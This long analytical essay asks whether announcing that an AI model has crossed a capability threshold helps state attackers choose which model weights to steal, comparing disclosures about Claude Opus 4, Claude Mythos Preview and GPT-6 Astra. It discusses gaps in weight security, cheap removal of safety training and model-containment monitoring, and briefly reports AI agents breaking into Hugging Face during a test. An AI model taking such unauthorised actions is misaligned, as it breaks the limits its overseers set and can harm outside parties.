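# Announcing Stronger Safeguards for an AI Model: Transparency and the Signal to State Attackers

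## Model weights, capability thresholds and the argument against announcing them

Several companies that build advanced AI models have promised to protect a model more heavily once it reaches a defined level of dangerous ability. A threshold announcement is a public statement that a model has reached such a level, may have reached it, or now has the heavier protection. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made one in May 2025 when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards with Claude Opus 4. Customers, researchers and governments learn from such an announcement how dangerous the developer thinks the model could be. Anyone who wants to steal the model learns this too, including state attackers (intelligence services, and groups working for them, that target a particular developer with methods designed for the purpose). The argument against threshold announcements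 is that publicly identifying the model that most needs protection also shows attackers which model is most worth trying to steal.

### What a thief gains by taking the weights

A trained language model's weights are a very large set of numbers stored in a file. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well, and what the model can do afterwards depends on their final values. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that using a trained model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

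Besides computers, a thief needs the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. RAND regards the architecture as harder to keep secret than the weights, because an engineer can memorize it and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

Ordinary customers never hold the weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's machines, which run the model and return answers, so the developer can intervene at several points. For example, Anthropic runs classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), restricts who may use the model without them, and looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. These protections run on the developer's own systems, so a thief who runs a copy elsewhere avoids them. The stolen copy keeps only its trained tendency to refuse, which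 is easy to remove. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now heads the nonprofit Palisade Research, said in a talk that his group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars (Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). The developer also cannot patch or withdraw a copy on someone else's computers.

RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes model extraction and distillation, in which an attacker queries a model many times to reconstruct it or train an imitation. These methods require a model that the attacker can already query, and they produce traffic that the developer can monitor. Theft of the weights file has neither limitation, so it also threatens unreleased models.

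Unreleased models may be the ones a state wants most. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a government would earn much by selling public access to a stolen model, and thinks the weights alone reveal little about how the developer trained it. That knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out, so a thief can't take it as a single file. Banerjee sees more value in removing the model's guardrails for purposes such as surveillance or weapons development, and in stealing an internal model that speeds up AI research. He calls his post hastily written, and it lists plausible motives without evidence of what any particular state intends.

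### How developers tie safeguards to capabilities

Developers promise to protect dangerous models more heavily in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one. Under a framework, certain controls must be in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer defined in advance. Some of the controls are information security against theft, which Stelling and colleagues call containment. Others, such as filters and usage monitoring, guard against misuse by customers. One threshold can require both kinds, so an announcement of "stronger safeguards" may be mostly about customer misuse and only partly about theft.

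Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped the controls into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more capable models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. At first the levels described models as well as safeguards. Since October 2024 they have described only safeguards, so "an ASL-3 model" is loose shorthand for a model under ASL-3 protection.

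Anthropic found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In the post introducing its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. In such cases it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. An outsider who sees a safeguard level go up can therefore conclude only that the developer could not rule out the danger.

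Anthropic changed the policy's vocabulary when it rewrote the document in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, refers to "capability or usage thresholds" and the "mitigations" that each calls for. The four thresholds are help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. "ASL" now refers only to protections that Anthropic already maintains. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so it focuses instead on what argument a developer would have to make and which attackers that argument would have to cover.

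The attackers that the safeguards are meant to stop vary widely by threshold. For known chemical and biological weapons, the policy recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. Anthropic had already explained in May 2025 that it did not extend ASL-3 security to sophisticated insiders because the danger at that threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to lead to that. For novel weapons and automated research, the policy recommends protection that can withstand well-resourced teams, including those backed by top-tier states in the case of automated research. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

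OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, OpenAI revised it, reducing the scale to two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a model at High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at Critical also needs them during development. High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cyberattack, requires both security controls and safeguards against misuse. High capability in AI self-improvement requires only security controls, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability.

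OpenAI has since had to use the upper level. On 1 September 2026, it designated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. The names of the levels were still in use then, although OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

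### RAND's five security levels

Anthropic's ASL numbers are easy to confuse with the security levels (SLs) that RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. An SL describes how capable a thief the protection can withstand, not how dangerous the model is. RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes by their resources and skill, then drew on interviews with 32 experts to work out what it would take to hold off each class. The descriptions below draw on Ladish's account of the levels and on *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights from the research organisation FAR.AI.

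| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Random attempts by individuals |
| SL2 | Opportunistic criminals | Ransomware, mass phishing |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Lapsus$, the group that stole data from Nvidia in 2022 |
| SL4 | States making a moderate effort | A less capable state, or a top one with more urgent targets |
| SL5 | The most capable states making a top-priority effort | An intelligence service set on stealing this model |

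*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to set out requirements for the top security level, describes its attackers as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", and Anthropic cited that judgement when it rewrote its policy. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Both judgements predate a good deal of security work.

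The step from SL4 to SL5 matters most for the argument about announcements, because defending against the same state could require either level, depending on how highly that state prioritizes the target. Ladish gives the example of a company that ranks 400th on China's list of hacking priorities. SL4 might be enough for that company, but it would need SL5 if it moved to the top of the list, even if its own systems hadn't changed. The worry about threshold announcements is that they move a developer, or one of its models, up such a list.

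### The argument in four premises

The argument in this form is a reconstruction. Writers on weight theft supply parts of it, above all for the first premise, but they should not count as its advocates; Banerjee's list of motives, for one, does not mention announcements at all. Spelled out, the argument needs four claims:

1. A state attacker has few good chances to steal a model, and so gains from knowing which model to target.
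2. From a threshold announcement, the attacker learns something it did not already know.
3. The attacker acts on what it has learned, and the resulting harm exceeds any deterrent effect of the announced defences.
4. The public benefit of the announcement is smaller than this cost, or the developer could secure the benefit in a quieter way.

All four have to hold. (Someone who gave each of them a 70% chance, and thought them independent, would put the whole argument at about 24%.)

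It helps to be exact about the cost. The right comparison is between two developers who strengthen their protection in the same way, one of whom announces it while the other keeps silent. Let $q$ be the probability that a state attacker makes a serious attempt on the model, $s$ the chance that the attempt succeeds, and $L$ the loss if it does. With $A$ for the announced case and $S$ for the silent one, the disclosure cost, meaning the extra expected loss because the announcement informed the attacker, is

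$$(q_A s_A - q_S s_S) \cdot L$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an announcement raises the probability of an attempt from 10% to 15%, and that one attempt in five succeeds either way. The probability of theft then rises from 2% to 3%. An attacker who gives the model higher priority may also commit better people and tools, which would raise the success rate $s$ too. The announcement doesn't change the probability of theft if the attacker was going to make its best attempt regardless, and lowers it if the announced defences deter the attacker. Comparing the announced model with the same model before its upgrade would be a mistake, because that mixes the effect of the safeguards with the effect of announcing them.

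The argument for premise 1 is that first-rate operations are expensive. Ladish thinks that advanced state actors can break into almost any target but have to be "somewhat judicious" about which, because of the expense. Part of that expense is zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered. Each use of a zero-day risks exposing it, after which the maker repairs the flaw and the attacker spends millions of dollars on another. RAND likewise says that even the most advanced states infrequently carry out the top class of operation, in which a dedicated team tailors its work to a single organisation. Banerjee adds that developers would tighten their security after a theft, so an attacker might have only "one chance". That makes timing important. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness (2024) that stealing GPT-4 would do little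 for China, whereas stealing a model able to automate AI research could wipe out the American lead. An attacker with one good attempt would want to save it for the second model, and would need to recognise that model when it appeared.

An attacker who is already inside, though, does not have to choose. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also reuse their tools, so one more operation costs much less than building the capability did. Banerjee himself would not be surprised if attackers had many chances. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. That was a guess, and it was about research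 and code rather than weights, but an attacker in anything like that position could copy every model as it appeared and work out later which ones were valuable. Weights run to terabytes, however, so copying them is easier to notice than copying code. The strength of the objection also depends on how a developer divides up its systems. Late in 2026 Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. An intruder in the company's ordinary network would presumably need a second break-in to reach those clusters, and would again have to decide whether the model was worth it.

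Public evidence cannot show how many chances a state attacker has, because the most successful operations are the least likely to become public. Everything that follows therefore assumes Premise 1. If it is false, and attackers routinely copy whatever a developer trains, disclosure does almost no harm, regardless of the other three premises.

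## What three announcements disclosed: ASL-3 in 2025, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

Whether an announcement can help a thief depends on what the developer discloses, and so far developers have made quite different choices. Anthropic published a long technical report when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, after a leak had revealed much of the news. OpenAI began talking about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, almost four weeks before it released the model.

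An intelligence service reading these documents would look for signs of which model is worth stealing and for what purpose. It would want to know which controls guard the weights, how complete they are, and which attackers the developer did not design them to stop. It would also look for information about timing, such as how soon the developer will release the model and whether stricter protection is coming.

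In the formula for the disclosure cost, information about value mostly affects $q$, the probability of a serious attempt, and information about defences mostly affects $s$, the chance that the attempt succeeds. Information about timing can affect both, because an attacker who expects stricter controls next month has a reason to try this month, when an attempt is also more likely to work.

### Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3

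On 22 May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and put only Opus 4 under ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's technical report for the launch, explains why. Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. It also behaved more worryingly when experts probed it, and was better at using tools. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried before. Sonnet 4 had improved too, but it did not come near the threshold. The report therefore gave anyone deciding which model's weights to steal the developer's own ranking of the two, with reasons.

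Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection, but it could not rule out the need. It said that it might remove the extra safeguards if further tests were reassuring. It had also concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protection. A reader could therefore infer that the model was more dangerous than 3.7 Sonnet, possibly over the ASL-3 threshold, and below the ASL-4 threshold.

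That range meant less to a state than the label might suggest. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A government with a weapons programme already employs people who know far more. The threshold doesn't measure how useful a model would be for espionage, military planning or AI research. Crossing it is still weak evidence of general ability, because Anthropic listed tool use and multi-step work among what set Opus 4 apart, and those skills are useful for almost anything.

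Anthropic disclosed much more about its defences. It had added over 100 security controls and described several in some detail. The most unusual was a limit on outbound data, which it called an egress bandwidth control. Weights are large files, so capping the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold them makes the weights slow to steal. For example, using invented numbers, sending a one-terabyte file would take about 22 hours through a connection capped at 100 megabits per second, and about three months at 1 megabit per second. The longer the transfer takes, the more chances the defenders have to notice and block it.

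Anthropic did not publish its cap. It called the control preliminary and said it expected over time to reach rates so low that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, which implies that its rates were not yet that low. It also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no outside connection.

The other controls were more conventional. An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. This made it less likely that one stolen account would be enough to get the weights. Employees' computers would run only approved programs, and this restriction, together with monitoring software, blocked "less sophisticated malware". Changes to sensitive code needed cryptographic signatures and, in some cases, extra reviewers.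 Anthropic said 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% anticipated in the standard. It also said it still had to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them, but did not say where those were.

I doubt that such a list would help anyone break in.

Most of these measures are standard practice, and a competent intruder would expect them. The admissions that the work was unfinished are more useful to an intruder, because they suggest that in May 2025 someone who had already reached the weights might still have been able to get them out, and that this would become harder with time.

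The most direct statement about defences concerned states. Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to protect against hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, for instance with novel chains of attack or by compromising an insider. The argument against announcements is about these state attackers. Anthropic also excluded about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and any insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights.

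Anthropic excluded such attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reason fits a threshold about amateurs, since a state that can already make nerve agents gains little from a model's help with chemistry. It fits less well with the other motives for theft that Banerjee lists. Anthropic did not claim that it could stop a state, but a state would not necessarily have succeeded, because controls built against criminals slow states down too. The wording of the exclusion came from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so the announcement added only that the exclusion now applied to a particular model.

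Anthropic withheld details of the threat models it had prioritised (the specific routes by which someone might use the model to build a weapon) to avoid making attempts at misuse more likely. It also redacted a companion document, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), whose internal version contains "information that could enable threat actors".

Even with redactions, that document includes figures on how well the filters against misuse held up. In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight, taking 50 hours on average. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and might be less robust. It published nothing comparable on theft. It mentioned penetration tests and simulated attacks on its systems but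 gave no results from them.

The announcement revealed little that would help a thief decide when to act. Anthropic released the model, switched on the safeguards and published the report together, so outsiders never knew about a dangerous model that still lacked its new protection (although the company had warned earlier in 2025 that ASL-3 was near). But Anthropic also said it would next improve its limits on outbound data and its measures against sophisticated insiders, which would have given a thief who took those plans seriously a reason to act early.

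### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first learned of Mythos through an accidental leak. On 26 March 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a searchable public data store. The company's publishing software made uploaded files public by default. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos, the model was "far ahead" of any other in cyber capabilities, and the company planned to give defenders access first. A spokesperson confirmed that early customers were testing a new model and called it a step change. The drafts then seem to have circulated online. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) described two versions, differing only in the model's name, Mythos or Capybara.

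An attacker who read the news therefore knew the model's name, what it was good at and that it was finished, 12 days before Anthropic announced it. The data store held close to 3,000 unpublished files. One described an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives at an English country house. Anthropic's chief executive would attend, and guests would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Intelligence services collect details like that about people and places, and a developer would never put them in a threshold announcement.

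Within days, Anthropic had a second accident and leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Neither leak involved the weights, and a badly configured publishing tool is poor evidence about the security of the machines that hold them. Still, a state attacker could reasonably conclude that ordinary mistakes were getting past the company's checks while it held a model it considered unusually dangerous.

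The official announcement came on 7 April, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Glasswing is a programme that gives selected organisations access to the model so that they can find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic claimed that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of those it described without human steering. Its examples included:

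- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem;
- a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that took an ordinary user to complete control of the machine.

These are the developer's own claims, though the maintainers of all three projects had patched the flaws by then, so outsiders could check them.

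A state attacker could learn far more about a model's value from this than from the ASL-3 announcement. The model produced costly zero-days in bulk, so an intelligence service that stole it could hope to recover the cost of the theft by using it in its own operations.

The announcement of Mythos Preview barely concerned a formal threshold. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, and the company wrote in its *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's testing, that the policy had not required it to withhold general release. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but believed it had not passed the one for novel weapons.

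Its verdict on automated research is probably the most interesting of these to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic concluded that the model could not dramatically accelerate research, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. An attacker waiting to steal a model that can automate AI research, as in Aschenbrenner's argument, could learn even from this negative finding that the model was probably not yet capable enough but the next one might be.

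Anthropic gave only a limited group of organisations access to the model. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and added over 40 organisations that it did not name. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described an initial group of roughly 50 partners and announced about 150 more in over 15 countries. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before gaining access. Like ordinary customers, partners never hold the weights, so adding partners does not create more copies to steal. An attacker who broke into a partner's account would gain only monitored use of the model.

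Two other details bear more directly on theft. Anthropic said that participants could reach the model through its own service and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which suggests whose machines run it. (Under ASL-3, outside hosts had to have equivalent security controls.) It also disclosed that it held details of many unrepaired flaws. For these it published only cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from a text that let a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. A state attacker might want the list of flaws almost as much as the weights, and publishing hashes does not protect the list itself from theft.

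Anthropic said very little about the security of the weights. The Glasswing announcement does not mention it. In the system card's passage on known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic listed controls against weight theft among its protections and judged the protections as a whole "equal to or stronger than" its historical ASL-3 ones. The minimum was therefore a standard whose scope excluded state attackers. Outsiders could not tell from Anthropic's wording whether the actual protection was slightly or far above that minimum.

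According to the system card, Anthropic first used an early version internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. It had kept the model out of the news for about a month before the leak, despite sharing it with some partners. By the time Anthropic published the date, an attacker could no longer use those weeks. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If so, a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would keep its advantage for a year at most. That would make it less valuable to a slow attacker and give a fast one a reason to hurry.

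### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went public much earlier in the process. On 7 August 2026 it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after giving the news to Axios, which reported it in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Tests over the previous few days had shown large advances, and the night before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI said it disclosed this because it wanted to be transparent with the public and with people who work on safety and security.

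Under OpenAI's published definition, a model is at the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Offensive cyber units do both kinds of work, so the value to a state was as plain as with Mythos Preview, though on 7 August that value was only a possibility.

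OpenAI also said that it was still building stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". Meanwhile, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. An attacker could infer that some of this work had been going on under controls that OpenAI no longer thought good enough, and that the replacements were not all in place. The pause would have reduced the exposure somewhat, since a halted project does not need the weights loaded on its machines, but an attacker could still try to steal the stored weights.

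Eleven days later, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. It was also removing shared services that might be vulnerable, cutting back standing privileges (access rights that an account holds permanently), and arranging its networks so that a single compromised workload could not reach the internet.

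OpenAI even gave the response times of its new monitoring system. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

OpenAI built most of this after the Hugging Face break-in, to contain its own models, and the monitoring in particular is for tracking what a model does. Network isolation is also relevant to theft, because a barrier that keeps a model from reaching the internet hinders a person trying to send the weights out. When a developer describes how it contains its models, it is therefore partly describing how it protects them from thieves, whether or not it thinks of it that way.

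On 1 September OpenAI dropped the earlier "cannot rule out" wording and said that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two zero-days nobody had asked it about. With experts directing the work, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the computer underneath, and on a hardened operating system it went from an unprivileged account to full control. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, told reporters at a briefing that day that the model could do this kind of work "across many well-protected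 systems".

The September statement says less about theft than the August one. OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover two routes to severe harm, malicious people using the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. A thief would count as a malicious user on a broad reading, but the protections OpenAI listed against misuse were refusals, classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure has little bearing on theft.

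It did contain news about timing. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August, and it said the runs it had been holding back were for future versions of Astra. An attacker willing to wait thus learned that a successor was in training and roughly when the work had resumed. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the most capable the company had ever broadly deployed.

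Of everything the two companies published, OpenAI's statement of 7 August comes closest to the situation described in the argument against announcements. OpenAI named an unreleased model, tied it to an ability that states want, and made clear that it was still putting the model's protections in place. The gap in protection would have existed without the statement, but the statement meant that outsiders knew about it for the 27 days until release.

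### The three compared

What each announcement could add depended partly on whether a state could get access to the model at the time. Opus 4 went on sale the day Anthropic announced its safeguards, so a state could buy access and test the model itself. It couldn't do this with Astra in August, or with Mythos Preview unless it got hold of a partner's access, so for those two models it depended much more on what the developers said, or on leaks and spying.

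The companies also became less specific about weight security as the models became more useful to states. In 2025 Anthropic described its controls one by one for a model whose threshold concerned amateurs. For Mythos Preview it only compared its security with an older standard, and for Astra OpenAI gave only a phrase about weight protections and encryption. Three cases from two companies are too few to show a policy, and OpenAI described its research environments in some detail. But this is the change one would expect if the companies wanted to tell the public about a danger without helping a thief get in.

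| | Claude Opus 4 (ASL-3) | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | Possible help to amateurs with CBRN weapons; Sonnet 4 cleared | Thousands of zero-days, found largely without human steering; probably unable to automate AI research | Possibly Critical for cyberattack on 7 August; designated Critical on 1 September |
| **Defences** | Over 100 controls, several described; limits on outbound data still preliminary; state attackers out of scope | Protections at least equal to ASL-3, with no details on weight security | New weight protections and encryption under way; non-compliant work paused; network isolation and monitoring described |
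| **Timing** | Safeguards, launch and announcement together | Announced six weeks after internal use began; rivals expected to catch up in 6–12 months | Announced the day after OpenAI reached its conclusion; training of future versions restarted on 28 August |
| **Already public?** | Yes, released the same day | Existence leaked 12 days earlier; access limited to about 50 organisations | No; released 27 days after the first statement |

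## How much an announcement adds to what a state attacker already knows

Premise 2 of the argument is that a state attacker learns something new from a threshold announcement. How much the announcement matters depends on how far it changes what the attacker already believes. An intelligence service that had already chosen Claude Opus 4 as a target, for example, would have gained little from hearing that Anthropic also thought the model might be dangerous.

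### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a model "matters" if it is valuable enough for the attacker to spend one of its few good attempts on. An announcement is evidence that a model matters only if the developer is more likely to make it for such a model than for an ordinary one. The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{announcement} \mid \text{the model matters})}{P(\text{announcement} \mid \text{the model does not matter})}$$

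To update a belief, the attacker converts it to odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the attacker learns nothing.

Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of announcing stronger safeguards for a model that matters and a 30% chance for one that does not. An announcement then triples the odds that the model matters. An attacker who thought this was 10% likely had odds of 1 to 9, which become 3 to 9, or 25%. Silence is also evidence that the model does not matter, because it has a 10% chance for a model that matters and a 70% chance for one that does not.

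| Belief beforehand | After an announcement | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | about 2% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 95% | about 98% | about 73% |

A developer that usually announces stronger safeguards helps an attacker rule out the models it doesn't mention, but an attacker learns nothing from the silence of a developer that never makes announcements. Anthropic ruled out a model explicitly when it said that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger safeguards.

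The announcement raises the estimate of the attacker who starts at 50% the most, but it may do more harm through its effect on the attacker who starts at 10%. If attackers make a serious attempt on any model they think is at least 20% likely to matter, the announcement leads the attacker who started at 10% to make one. The attacker who started at 50% would have tried anyway, although it might now commit better people.

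### What raises and lowers the ratio

Attackers learn less from an announcement when the developer adds safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model needed it, and a developer who acts on that basis will sometimes announce safeguards for a model that turns out not to need them. If the 0.3 in the example rises to 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.5, and an attacker who was 50% confident becomes 60% confident instead of 75%. OpenAI's first statement about GPT-6 Astra was similarly tentative, and the firm designation in September gave attackers more reason to believe the ability was real.

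The ratio also depends on whether the developer and the attacker care about the same abilities. The ASL-3 threshold concerned amateurs and weapons of mass destruction, so a model could cross it and be mediocre at breaking into computers, or be excellent at breaking into computers without crossing it. An ASL-3 announcement is therefore weak evidence for an attacker who wants a hacking tool. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability covers work that offensive cyber units do, so the ratio for an announcement based on that definition should be considerably higher for such an attacker.

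Attackers can also learn about a model from information other than its safeguard level. For example, Anthropic published repaired flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD and the Linux kernel, which it could hardly have done if the model were bad at finding flaws. This is much stronger evidence of the model's ability than the name of a safeguard level. General praise is weaker evidence, since companies praise their mediocre products too.

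An attacker with several pieces of evidence can't simply multiply their ratios together, because a fact reported twice would then count twice. It should instead calculate the ratio for an announcement given everything it already knows. For example, anyone who believed the leaked Mythos draft would have expected an official announcement along the same lines, so the general claim about cyber capabilities added little for them when Anthropic made it. The number of zero-days and the worked examples probably added more.

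### ASL-3 after Claude Opus 4

If a developer gives every new flagship the same safeguard level, the level stops distinguishing one flagship from another, and the ratio approaches 1. Something close to this happened with ASL-3. Anthropic's system cards give these levels for its releases from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | Release | Safeguard level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 |
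| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 |

In May 2025 the safeguard level distinguished two models that went on sale on the same day. From September onwards, the only one of these releases without ASL-3 was Haiku 4.5. It belongs to Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line, so an attacker could tell without the safeguard level that it was not the flagship. By November an attacker could have predicted the level of Opus 4.5 before Anthropic published it, and so would have learned almost nothing from the publication.

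The ASL-3 label also did not help attackers choose among the Opus models, although a thief would much rather have the newest. Even Mythos Preview, whose protections Anthropic compared only with ASL-3, would have looked much like Opus 4 to an attacker going by the label alone.

The first use of a safeguard level is therefore the most informative to an attacker, and each announcement reveals less as the developer applies that level more widely. If the developer introduces a stricter level and at first applies it to a single model, the announcement becomes more informative again.

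### Released models

An attacker can already learn a lot about a model that is on public sale. It can read the system card and compare benchmark scores, including those from independent testers. It can roughly estimate the model's size from its price, because larger models usually cost more to run. The release also shows that the developer has finished the model and thinks it is good enough to sell.

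A state attacker can also learn how useful a model is for espionage by using it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a hacking group had used AI at nearly every stage of operations against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets. The group's methods were consistent with those of Russia-based Midnight Blizzard, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The group allegedly used AI to build a system that checked whether security software had flagged its malware and rewrote the code until it escaped detection.

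However, a state that buys access to a model cannot fully test the abilities that the thresholds cover, because refusals and classifiers block requests for help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. The developer can test the model without those safeguards and may publish its conclusions about what the model can do, which could be news to the state even if the model has been on sale for months. Still, the state can get around some of the safeguards with jailbreaks, and it can guess a good deal from how the model handles related tasks. A model that is excellent at ordinary programming, for example, is unlikely to be very bad at writing attack code. For a released flagship model, the attacker probably starts near the bottom row of the illustration, where an announcement moves its belief by about three percentage points.

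### Unreleased models

Most of these sources are unavailable while the model is still inside the company. It has no price, no independent benchmark results and usually no system card, and nobody outside can send it a request. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on internal models, points out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use before release, when the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see their abilities. It also argues that a country that wants to move from fast follower to leader would have to steal these internal models, because by the time of release it is months too late.

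A state often knows least about the models most worth stealing, so an announcement about one of them can add the most to what it knows. An attacker who had heard only that OpenAI was training a new model would have learned a lot from the company's first statement about Astra.

An announcement adds less because an attacker already knows that the leading developers nearly always have a better model internally than the one they sell. It could therefore aim for the newest model without waiting for an announcement. This works well for a state that wants to keep up, but less well for one that is saving a single good attempt for a model that can automate AI research, because that state has to know whether the newest model can do that.

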